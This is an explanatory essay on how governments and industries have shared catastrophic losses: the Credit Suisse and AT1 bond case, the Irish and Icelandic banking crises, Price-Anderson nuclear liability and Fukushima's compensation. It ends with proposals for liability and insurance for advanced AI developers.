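Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, failed the same month after years of losses and scandals. On 15 March its share price fell by nearly a quarter when its largest shareholder said it would provide no more capital. The Swiss National Bank provided 168 billion Swiss francs in emergency loans, which Laeven and Valencia put at about a fifth of Swiss GDP. On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The state agreed to bear up to 9 billion francs of losses on Credit Suisse's assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and to guarantee up to 100 billion francs of the central bank's lending. UBS ended both arrangements within five months, and the state paid out nothing.

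When UBS bought Credit Suisse in 2023, depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing. UBS paid the shareholders 3 billion francs, which some observers thought cheap, as Burroughes (2025) notes. Holders of additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds lost the most. Banks began issuing these bonds after 2008 so that private investors would take losses before the public did. They pay high interest, but the bank can stop repaying them or convert them into shares if it gets into trouble. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write down all of its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs, to zero.

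In the 2023 rescue of Credit Suisse, shareholders got something while holders of its AT1 bonds got nothing, which reversed the usual order of payment. About 3,000 bondholders appealed. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court found for them in a test case, summarised in its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). The bond contract allowed a write-down only after certain events, and the court held that none had occurred. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the weekend of the rescue, and the public support had provided cash rather than capital. The court also held that the write-down order lacked an adequate statutory basis and that the government's emergency ordinance was unconstitutional in several respects.

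Three years after the weekend rescue of Credit Suisse, the courts are still deciding who bears its largest loss. No money has moved, and the court has yet to decide whether to restore the bonds. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal, calling the write-down part of the package that stabilised the bank, and UBS has also appealed. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a separate claim of about $370 million against Switzerland on grounds of state immunity, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*.

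The Swiss finance ministry cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's executive board and cut them by half for the next level of managers and by a quarter for the level below that. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reports that Switzerland's top court upheld those cuts in September 2026. The judges said that paying the bonuses later, even after UBS had given up the state aid, would still let bankers profit from the aid and create perverse incentives.

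### How an expected rescue encourages risk

The incentives the judges had in mind are those of moral hazard. Suppose the managers of the small bank with assets of 100 and debts of 90 can swap its assets for a gamble that is equally likely to end up worth 120 or 70. The gamble is worth 95 on average, 5 less than the original assets. If it wins, the owners have 30 left after paying the debts. If it loses, they have nothing, because limited liability means they don't have to cover the shortfall. The owners therefore average 15, up from the 10 they started with. The creditors get either 90 or 70, an average of 80, so they lose more than the owners gain.

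Creditors who expect this will demand a higher repayment. To get back 90 on average, they need 110 when the gamble wins, because they get only 70 when it loses. The owners would then have an even chance of 10 or nothing, an average of 5, so they would do better not to gamble. If the creditors expect the government to repay them, they have no reason to ask for more than 90. The owners then take the gamble, and the public pays 20 half the time. People call a bank "too big to fail" when creditors expect the government to repay them because the bank's collapse would do too much damage.

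Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for TARP, argued that the rescues would encourage the surviving firms to take needless risks, and critics cited by HousingWire saw this as the programme's real harm. Some evidence supports him. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared banks that received TARP capital with other applicants and found that the rescued banks went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities. The banks added this risk largely within the categories that regulators use to measure it, so their official capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose.

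A government can reduce moral hazard by making the owners and managers lose even when it protects the creditors. The FDIC did this at SVB, where shareholders lost their investment and the top managers lost their jobs. But in the example, the creditors are the ones who can stop the gamble by charging for it, and they no longer do so once they feel safe.

### Why promises of no bailout are hard to believe

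Announcing that the government will never rescue a bank is an obvious answer that tends to fail. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in 1977, using the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it declares that it won't put up dams or levees. But if people build houses anyway, protecting the houses becomes worth the money, so the government will do it, and the builders know this from the start.

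Suppose a rescue costs 10 and letting the bank fail would cost the economy 50. Before a crisis, the government wants creditors to believe it will refuse a rescue, because that belief makes banks safer. Once the crisis comes, refusing costs 40 more than a rescue, and most of the benefit of refusing would come in a future crisis that other politicians will have to handle. In the best-known refusal, the US government let Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, but the Fed agreed to lend to AIG the next day.

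Lenders seem to take expected government support into account. One way to measure the effect is to compare the interest rates that large and small banks pay, after adjusting for risk. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that expected support had been worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. These estimates vary widely with the method. Large banks might borrow more cheaply even without that expectation, because their bonds are easier to trade and their business is more diverse.

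Regulators reply that the rules have changed. Since 2008 large banks have had to hold several times as much capital, so their owners have more to lose. They must also issue long-term debt that regulators can turn into capital if they fail, and write plans for closing themselves down. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred the Fed from emergency lending to a single failing firm and gave the FDIC power to wind up large financial companies that are not banks.

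The change appears in borrowing costs. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, tested 42 statistical models. In all of them, large American banks had paid less than small ones on their bonds in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, the large banks were paying more by 2011–13. When the auditors put crisis levels of risk into the models for 2013, the large banks' advantage returned in most of them. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu later compared the price of insurance against a bank's default with the risk of insolvency implied by its share price. They concluded that investors thought a rescue of the largest American banks much less likely after Lehman's collapse than before.

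The events of 2023 count partly against the regulators. Switzerland had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, and the Financial Stability Board found that it could have been carried out, but the authorities feared the effect on markets and chose a subsidised merger. In the United States, the government protected large depositors at two banks that were not on the list of those too big to fail. But holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds and SVB's bondholders lost money, unlike most creditors of rescued banks in 2008. Creditors now have reason to expect that some of them will lose money, but they cannot know in advance which ones.

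Switzerland's merger also left it with one big bank instead of two. UBS's assets are larger than Switzerland's annual GDP, so a future Swiss government might want to rescue it but lack the money. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted to make UBS back 90 per cent of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with its own highest-quality capital, and a lower-house committee has since agreed. UBS would need about $16 billion more capital, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*. UBS says the plan would hurt its ability to compete, and its management has hinted that the bank could move abroad.

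## Ireland and Iceland, where bank losses outgrew the state

In the autumn of 2008, Ireland and Iceland had banks too large for the state to rescue alone, a problem that Swiss politicians now worry about. Ireland guaranteed nearly everything its banks owed, and two years later it had to borrow from abroad to honor the guarantee. Iceland protected domestic deposits and left most of the losses with the banks' foreign creditors.

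### The Irish guarantee

Irish banks had financed a property boom with money from abroad. Their net foreign borrowing rose from 19 per cent of gross national product (GNP) in late 2003 to 64 per cent in early 2007, according to *Distinctive Features of the Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, 2023). GNP is a better measure for Ireland than GDP, which includes the large profits that foreign multinationals book there. Patrick Honohan became governor of Ireland's central bank a year after the guarantee, so he is writing partly about his own decisions.

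On 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, Irish officials realised that Anglo Irish Bank, Ireland's third-largest bank, could not make its payments the next day. The other main banks could last perhaps a few more weeks. Overnight the government decided to guarantee the debts of six banks for two years. The New Bagehot Project's *Bank Debt Guarantee Programs* records that the guarantee covered deposits, ordinary bonds and even some subordinated debt, and was much broader than the American scheme or those elsewhere in Europe.

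The guarantee came to about €440 billion, or 2.6 times Ireland's GNP in 2007. The government had net debt of only €38 billion and the highest possible credit rating. The central bank had told ministers that the banks were solvent, so they could hope the guarantee would cost nothing, like the American one for money-market funds. Money flowed back into the banks for the rest of the year. The price of insurance against default fell for the banks and rose for the Irish state.

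But the banks were insolvent. Dublin house prices fell by 61 per cent in real terms over five years. A new state agency paid €32 billion for property loans with a face value of €74 billion, forcing the banks to recognise their losses. In December 2008 the government had set aside €10 billion to recapitalise the largest banks. The gross cost of the rescue reached some €64 billion, according to TheJournal.ie's *30 Days in September* (2013). Honohan puts the net cost at about €37 billion, or 27 per cent of GNP in the year GNP was lowest. *The banking crisis in Ireland* (Baudino, Murphy and Svoronos, 2020) puts it at €41.7 billion, using values from the end of 2018.

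When building stopped, the government also lost the taxes it had collected on house sales, building materials and developers' profits, just as more people claimed unemployment benefit. Honohan thinks the budget would have been unsustainable by mid-2010 even if the banks had cost nothing. Gross public debt rose from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2007 to about 120 per cent in 2012.

### How banks and governments drag each other down

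Suppose a country has a national income of 100 and public debt of 30. Its banks have capital of 15 and assets of 300, including 20 of the government's own bonds. Property loans then lose 30, which wipes out the banks' capital and leaves a shortfall of 15. The state borrows 30 to cover the shortfall and restore the capital, so its debt doubles to 60. The recession reduces tax revenue and raises benefit spending, and the resulting deficits add another 30 to the debt.

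The government now owes 90, and lenders start to doubt that it can repay them. They ask for 8 per cent interest instead of 3. Once the government refinances its debt at the new rate, its yearly interest bill rises from 2.7 to 7.2. It raises taxes and cuts spending to pay the bill. The higher taxes and lower spending weaken the economy, so more of the banks' borrowers default.

The government's troubles also hurt the banks. If its existing bonds lose a quarter of their market value, the banks' holding of 20 falls by 5, a third of their new capital. Depositors who doubt the government also doubt its guarantee, so they move their money abroad. The banks then need more public capital, which adds to the public debt and raises the government's interest rate again.

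Lenders' fears about a government can be self-fulfilling, much as depositors' fears are in Diamond's example. Lenders who fear default demand higher interest, and a government that can pay its debts at 3 per cent may be unable to at 8 per cent. Honohan thinks this describes the Irish state in 2010 but not the Irish banks, whose losses would have exceeded their capital even in calm markets.

In November 2010 Ireland's ten-year borrowing cost reached 5 percentage points above Germany's, and even ordinary savers were withdrawing money from the main banks. The banks survived on loans from the euro area's central banks. Ireland could not create euros on its own, so it depended on the European Central Bank (ECB) to allow this lending. When the government announced in March 2011 that the banks needed still more capital, rating agencies cut the state's credit rating again. The gap with Germany's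 borrowing cost peaked at over 12 points that July.

By then Ireland no longer had to borrow at market rates. It had asked for help on 21 November 2010, and the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed an €85 billion programme a week later. Foreign lenders provided €67.5 billion and Ireland the rest. In return, Ireland had to cut its deficit and shrink and recapitalise its banks.

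The loans initially carried an interest rate of nearly 6 per cent, and Moody's responded to the programme by cutting Ireland's rating by five notches. In mid-2011 the European lenders reduced their rate to roughly their own borrowing cost, and they later doubled the time to repay. Honohan estimates that these concessions, together with early repayment of the IMF and a cheap refinancing of the debt from the bank rescue, saved about 20 per cent of a year's GNP. He doubts that Ireland could have sustained its debt without them. The programme ended in 2013, with Ireland borrowing from investors again.

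### Iceland splits its banks

Iceland had about 330,000 people and three large banks. The banks' assets grew from about one year's GDP in 1998 to nine years' GDP in 2008 (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017, *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Iceland*). The banks owed much of their debt in foreign currency. Iceland's central bank could create unlimited krónur but not euros or pounds, and selling new krónur to buy them would have driven the króna down further.

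Iceland briefly tried to nationalise one of its three big banks, which contributed to a downgrade of the state's own credit rating. All three banks then failed within a week in October 2008. The IMF's *Iceland* (2012) describes them as "too big-to-save".

Late on 6 October parliament passed an Emergency Act, which *A Full Recovery* (Jónsson and Sigurgeirsson, 2016) describes as an attempt to cut the link between the banks and the state. The financial regulator seized the banks and set up three new ones, which took over the domestic deposits and loans. The loans were written down by 50 to 60 per cent. Foreign assets and most other debts stayed in the old banks.

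The Act also moved depositors ahead of bondholders. Suppose a failed bank has assets worth 50 and owes 30 to depositors and 70 to bondholders. If they rank equally, everyone gets half of what they are owed. If depositors come first, they get their 30 in full, and the bondholders share the other 20, about 29 per cent of what they are owed. The bondholders then bear the whole loss, so protecting depositors requires no public money.

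Iceland spent public money on the crisis, and Benediktsdóttir and colleagues reject the popular story that it simply let its banks go bust. The government guaranteed domestic deposits and put capital into the new banks, and the central bank lost heavily on loans made shortly before the collapse. In 2012 the IMF put the net cost at about 20 per cent of GDP. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues later estimated it at about 5 per cent and thought a small gain possible. One reason for the lower estimate was that the old banks' estates had paid the state large sums in a settlement that let them send money to their foreign creditors.

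Iceland restricted the movement of money out of the country, so taking it out required permission. Foreigners held króna assets worth about 40 per cent of GDP, and a rush to sell them would have caused the króna to collapse. Many households and firms had loans linked to foreign currencies or to inflation, so a further fall would have increased their debts. The controls also left savers with few places to put their money except Icelandic government bonds, which helped the government finance its deficit. Most of the restrictions lasted until 2017.

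Even so, Iceland needed foreign currency. The IMF and friendly countries lent it about $5 billion, or 40 per cent of GDP by the estimate in VoxEU's *Iceland’s programme with the IMF 2008–11*. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden pledged half of that.

### The Icesave dispute

Landsbanki, one of the three failed banks, had sold online savings accounts called Icesave to more than 400,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands. Their deposits equalled about 60 per cent of Iceland's GDP, far more than the country's deposit insurance fund could pay. The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and asked Iceland for reimbursement. Iceland's parliament approved two repayment deals, but the president refused to sign them and voters rejected both, in March 2010 and April 2011. The dispute delayed the IMF programme because the Nordic countries had tied their loans to progress in resolving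 it.

The case went to the EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. European rules required each country to have a deposit guarantee scheme, but the court's *Judgment in Case E-16/11 EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland (“Icesave”)* (2013) held that the rules did not require the state to pay when the scheme failed in "a systemic crisis of the magnitude experienced in Iceland". The court also rejected the complaint that Iceland had discriminated unlawfully by protecting only domestic savers, because Iceland had moved their deposits to the new bank before the guarantee rules were triggered.

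The lawyer Albert Sanchez-Graells objected that the ruling made deposit guarantees much less effective (Sanchez-Graells, in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*). A guarantee that lapses in a very large crisis does little to stop depositors from running when one approaches. The ruling applies to the law as it stood then, and the European Union adopted stricter rules in 2014. The savers had already received their money. Icelanders had refused to bear the risk that Landsbanki's remaining assets would not cover the Icesave deposits, but by 2012 the IMF expected those assets to cover the deposits in full.

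### Which country chose better

| | Ireland | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in income | national income down 23% from 2007 to 2012, before adjusting for prices | real GDP down just over 10% by 2010, disposable income down about 20% |
| Highest unemployment | 16% | about 7.5% |
| Highest public debt | about 120% of GDP | 92% of GDP |
| Net public cost of the banks | 27% of GNP | about 5% of GDP |

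The income figures use different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the two countries, but the difference in unemployment is clearer. When the króna fell, prices rose faster than wages, and most Icelandic workers became poorer but kept their jobs. Ireland had no currency of its own to devalue. Private-sector employees who kept their jobs there lost little income, but many others spent long periods unemployed or emigrated.

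Opinions on Iceland's approach were sharply divided at first, but the economy later recovered. According to the IMF, it grew by an average of close to 4 per cent a year for eight years, and public debt fell to 35 per cent of GDP by 2018, though a tourist boom helped. These results count against Credit Writedowns' *Was the IMF programme in Iceland successful?* (2011), which argued that the programme had failed, pointing to collapsed investment and unsustainable public finances.

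In Ireland the main dispute is over the bondholders. The Irish Times' *Five things we’ve learned from the report* recounts that the national debt agency drew up a plan to recover €9.1 billion from them, but the ECB blocked it. The ECB feared that banks elsewhere in the euro area would have to pay more to borrow. The Irish Times' *EC says bailout programme ‘helped Ireland return to growth’* reports that the European Commission later defended sparing the creditors because of that danger and the lack of a suitable law. By contrast, the IMF's *Ireland Ex Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access Under the 2010 Extended Arrangement* concludes that unsecured creditors without a guarantee should take losses when a bank fails, provided the authorities can contain the wider risks.

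Even the full €9.1 billion would have covered only a quarter of the net cost. Narrowing the guarantee in 2008 could have saved more, but Honohan thinks the saving would have been moderate. He also thinks that letting the banks default one after another might have deepened the recession. Iceland probably made the better choice for its taxpayers, but it is much less certain that Ireland could have done the same while its banks depended on the ECB for cash.

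Both cases are evidence against the claim that banking crises end only when the state absorbs the losses. In Iceland, foreign creditors took most of the losses. Even in Ireland, the government bore only about a third of the banks' €108 billion of losses, and shareholders and subordinated bondholders bore most of the rest. But both governments protected domestic deposits and kept payments running, and it is hard to see how either crisis could have ended without that.

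### Who rescues a state

A loss absorber must be large relative to the loss. The Troubled Asset Relief Program cost the United States about 0.2 per cent of a year's GDP, while Ireland's bank rescue cost more than a quarter of a year's GNP.

A loss absorber also needs income that does not fall when the loss occurs. The Irish government had little debt in 2007, but it drew much of its revenue from the same property market as its banks, so its income fell just when it had to cover their losses. Arrow and Lind excluded this case when they argued that a state can bear risk at little cost.

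Larger lenders abroad came closer to meeting both conditions. Ireland produced less than 2 per cent of the euro area's output, and most of the area's other governments could still borrow cheaply. However, they had no rescue fund ready and had to improvise one when Greece ran into trouble in 2010 (Fernandes and Paulet, 2014).

The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Crisis exit strategy for Ireland* breaks down the €67.5 billion in loans. The IMF and a European Union fund each lent €22.5 billion. The European Commission had borrowed the fund's share from investors, with the Union's budget as security. Most of the rest came from a separate fund that borrowed against guarantees from euro-area governments. Britain, Sweden and Denmark lent the remainder directly.

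The IMF's money comes from its member countries, which pay in subscriptions called quotas and provide credit lines. Ireland's loan was more than 23 times its own quota, according to the IMF, so nearly all of it came from other members.

These lenders supplied cash and time, but they took over very little of the loss. Ireland repaid the IMF early, and the IMF made about $1 billion on the loan. Honohan argues that the European funds should have bought shares in the Irish banks instead of lending the government money to do so. Taxpayers across Europe would then have shared the risk. As it was, the funds helped mainly by charging less interest, and Irish taxpayers kept the debt.

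The IMF and the European Union are backed only by the taxpayers and central banks of their member states. The IMF can lend roughly $1 trillion, less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. It can also issue its members a reserve asset called special drawing rights, but a country that needs cash has to exchange them for another member's currency. That works while most members are unharmed, but if a catastrophe struck them all at once, they would have no larger economy to borrow from.

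## Nuclear accidents under Price-Anderson and at Fukushima

Governments improvised most of their bank rescues, but the US Congress decided in September 1957 who would pay for a nuclear accident and in what order, three months before the country's first full-scale civilian power reactor started up. No American accident has been large enough to test more than the first part of that arrangement. Japan's 2011 accident at Fukushima was much larger. Japanese law put the whole cost on the operator, but the state had to step in within months.

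### Why insurers would not cover reactors

Insurers normally set prices using thousands of past claims. In 1957 there were no claims to study and only a handful of reactors to insure, so the combined premiums would have been tiny compared with the damage a single reactor could do. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) list these as the standard obstacles to insuring nuclear risks in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. American insurers pooled the risk and offered $60 million of cover, less than 1 per cent of that damage.

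Companies that might have built or supplied reactors did not want to risk their survival on damages that private insurance wouldn't cover. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, thinks many of them would have stayed out of the industry without some limit on liability. The Price-Anderson Act capped liability at $560 million. Each operator of a large reactor bought $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised an indemnity covering up to another $500 million of the operator's liability to the public.

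For this indemnity, the government charged operators $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, so the operator of a 3-million-kilowatt reactor paid $90,000 a year. The fee did not depend on how carefully the operator ran the plant.

Private money gradually replaced the government's. By 1975, private insurance covered $125 million and federal indemnity covered $435 million, according to a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Congress then made the operators of all large reactors share the cost of an accident at any one of them, initially up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, the insurance and the shared levy together passed $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large operating reactors effectively ended.

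### Who would pay today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the current amounts. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether. A court can add a surcharge of 5 per cent. With the surcharge and the private insurance, the total is a little over $16 billion.

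Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor operators across the country split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. Even an operator whose plant ran perfectly has to pay, so the companies have a reason to care about one another's safety.

Operators pay the levy in yearly installments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly limit at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion in all, so collecting the full levy would take more than six years. The government can act much like a lender of last resort. To pay victims sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for money or, if Congress has approved it, borrow from the Treasury. The operators repay these advances with interest. If an operator cannot pay its share, the NRC may guarantee the payment and secure its claim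 against the plant.

Victims of a severe release can claim without proving that the operator was at fault. They must claim through this scheme because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it must approve any payments beyond 15 per cent of the cap, so that early claimants do not use up money needed for illnesses that appear years later.

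If the damage is $100 billion, the industry owes about $16 billion, and the other $84 billion has no designated payer. Under section 2210 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Congress will review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide "full and prompt compensation". Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, at least one compensation plan and suggestions for funding it. The money could come from general taxation or a new levy on the operators. But Congress decides what is necessary, and a plan is approved under this procedure only if the Senate passes a resolution for it within 60 session days.

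Papers on AI policy sometimes treat Price-Anderson as government cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024), for instance, cites the indemnification of nuclear operators as a precedent for the government acting as insurer of last resort. That fairly describes the arrangement before 1982. The Congressional Research Service also writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor operators above the liability cap, but the statute offers no such indemnity to large commercial reactors. It caps the operator's liability, and victims bear any uncompensated loss unless Congress acts. Most people probably assume that Congress would pay, which makes the arrangement an unwritten public backstop.

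Other parts of the Price-Anderson Act still provide written federal indemnities. For reactors under 100 megawatts, the government covers damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. For non-profit universities with research reactors, it covers liability above $250,000. The largest indemnity covers contractors who run Department of Energy nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident.

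Investors care whether a promise is written down or only assumed. In 2026 Japan agreed to help finance a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the talks stalled because the lenders feared liability for a meltdown in the US. US officials told the lenders they would bear none, but had not put this into legal terms, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which carries an extract from a Financial Times report.

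### What Three Mile Island cost

The largest accident under the Act began on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers had $140 million available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance staff were ready to advance them living expenses. People later returned several thousand dollars of unspent money at the insurers' request. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action by residents for economic losses.

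The last lawsuit ended in 2003. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million, of which Arceneaux and colleagues attribute $42 million to compensation and $29 million to expenses. The payments never reached the industry's shared layer. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the accident had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

Cleaning up the plant cost more than compensating the public. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, which Price-Anderson did not cover because it deals with harm to the public. The owner had $300 million of property insurance, and its customers, other utilities, and the state and federal governments helped pay the rest. The NRC now requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant.

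Three Mile Island shows that the private insurance can pay quickly after a modest release, but it provides no evidence about whether the operators of 95 reactors would pay $158 million per reactor, or what Congress would do afterwards.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that Price-Anderson was not a federal subsidy, because electricity prices include the cost of the insurance. Another defender, Benjamin Zycher, had argued that there is no subsidy until an accident exceeds the cap, which has never happened. The economist Anthony Heyes answered both in the magazine Regulation (2002). He wrote that the subsidy lies in the damage operators don't have to insure, which Fertel's argument doesn't address. He replied to Zycher that free insurance has a value even if no accident happens. The same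 was true of the protection American banks received in 2008.

Heyes is right that the cap has a value, but nobody knows how much. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) fitted a curve through the premiums that operators paid for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident, then used it to estimate what insurance for larger losses would cost. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. According to Grist, the federal Energy Information Administration estimated it at roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars, or $3 billion a year for the whole industry.

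Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements, and their correction cut the estimate by a factor of about ten. Heyes later called both estimates unreliable. The method assumes that insurers set premiums using the true odds of a catastrophe, and he thought nobody knew those odds.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 report on nuclear power, gives the lowest estimate of the subsidy, based on engineering studies. It puts the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It describes an accident that costs $500 billion and happens three times in 100 million years. That averages only $15,000 a year, so either the estimate includes other accidents or one of the printed figures is wrong. The office warned against treating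 the result as precise, and calculated that even a premium ten times higher would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of electricity.

The historical accident rate provides a rough check on these estimates. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the largest scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If one such accident happened every 10,000 reactor-years and did $100 billion of damage above the cap, fair insurance for that excess would cost $10 million per reactor per year, which is between the high and low estimates. But two accidents are a very small sample, and Chernobyl's design differed greatly from that of any American reactor.

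Abolishing the cap would not by itself remove the subsidy. A utility with $20 billion of assets cannot pay $100 billion of damages, so bankruptcy would limit its liability anyway. In defending the Act, the American Nuclear Society notes that a person who wins a lawsuit may still be unable to collect. This is a better argument for compulsory insurance than for a low cap. Operators would face close to the full cost only if they had to insure against it, and no insurer sells that much cover.

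Heyes also worried about moral hazard, since an operator that will not pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them. The operator still stands to lose its plant, and the NRC can forbid it to skimp on safety. Public safety then depends heavily on the quality of the regulator, which Heyes doubted.

### How Japan paid for Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. At the peak about 165,000 people had left their homes, some under orders and others by choice.

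Japan's 1961 compensation law set no cap on liability and made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), liable for all the damage whether or not it was at fault. The law exempted operators in the case of an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exemption. Tepco was required to have only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. Private policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so even this money came from the state, under a contract for which Tepco had paid a fee. The government now expects compensation alone to cost more than 75 times the required cover.

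Tepco could not pay, and the government had reasons not to let it go bankrupt. Tepco supplied electricity to greater Tokyo, and its staff were still trying to cool the reactors. It also owed bondholders about ¥5 trillion, and in a bankruptcy they would by law have been paid before its other creditors, including the evacuees.

Instead, parliament created a public fund in 2011, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The government gives the fund bonds that pay no interest. When Tepco needs money to compensate victims, the fund cashes some of the bonds at the Treasury and passes the money to Tepco as a grant. Tepco records the grant as income, so the compensation does not wipe out its capital. In 2012 the fund also paid ¥1 trillion for new Tepco shares that gave it just over half of the votes.

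In December 2023 the government raised its estimate of the accident's total cost to ¥23.4 trillion, about $160 billion at the time.

| Cost | Official estimate | Intended source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | ¥9.2 trillion | Tepco, other nuclear operators and electricity customers |
| Decommissioning the reactors | ¥8.0 trillion | Tepco |
| Decontaminating land | ¥4.0 trillion | profit from selling the fund's shares in Tepco |
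| Storing contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | national budget |

The fund recovers the compensation money through yearly contributions from Tepco and from Japan's other nuclear operators, which had no part in the accident. Since 2020 a charge for using the electricity grid has raised some of the money too, so households that buy no nuclear power also pay. The state pays the interest on the money it has borrowed in the meantime. The plan to sell the Tepco shares for a ¥4 trillion profit was optimistic, since it would need a price of roughly ¥1,500 per share and they traded far below that throughout 2023.

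The total may also rise. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated in 2019 that the accident would eventually cost between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion, depending mainly on how Japan disposes of contaminated water and soil. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage above $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts damage to the public at more than $90 billion. It calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about damage above that amount.

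Tepco's liability was unlimited, but the company could not cover it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay Tepco ¥13.3 trillion for failing to prepare for a tsunami, far more than they could afford. A higher court overturned the order in 2025. Tepco's shareholders kept their shares, which lost most of their value, and its bondholders lost nothing. In practice the law divided the cost among Tepco, its competitors, their customers and the state, much as an American compensation plan might. But Japan had to design this arrangement while the evacuees waited to be paid.

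The money helped contain the damage. It kept an organisation in place to cool the melted fuel and treat the water, and it gave evacuees an income, including ¥100,000 a month each for mental distress. But unlike a bank run, the accident could not be stopped by a promise alone, because the fuel still had to be cooled.

### What the money did not restore

In 2025, about 300 square kilometres of Fukushima prefecture remained closed to ordinary residence, and around 25,000 people still counted as evacuees. Futaba, a town of about 7,000 before the accident, partly reopened in 2022, but only around 200 people lived there by early 2025. Many former residents had found work and schools elsewhere. Compensation helped them build new lives, but it could not bring back the shops, neighbours and farms that would have given them a reason to return.

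The evacuation killed people. More than 40 patients from one hospital and its nursing home died during or soon after a chaotic transfer. The prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths, most of them of elderly people, to the aftermath of the disaster, though some of those who died had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. The United Nations committee that studies radiation found no documented harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation exposure from the accident.

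The work at the plant is also unfinished. About 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris lie in the three reactors. By the end of 2025 Tepco had retrieved less than one gram. The official plan is to finish decommissioning by 2051. About 14 million cubic metres of contaminated soil sit near the plant. The government has promised to move it out of the prefecture by 2045 but has not decided where it will go.

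### The nuclear precedent for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the independent researcher Cristian Trout makes the fullest case for copying the nuclear arrangement. Trout proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models be solely liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. A cap on liability would keep the risk insurable, and developers would have to buy the insurance.

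AI developers are partly judgment-proof, as Tepco was, meaning they could not pay a huge claim in full, so the threat of one deters them less than it should. When companies compete under great uncertainty, the one that most underestimates the danger will also tend to move fastest and win the market. A compulsory insurance premium makes that company pay now for a risk it might otherwise ignore. Trout argues that a liability cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, combined with insurance, gives victims more than unlimited liability would. Fukushima supports this, since Tepco had unlimited liability and almost no insurance.

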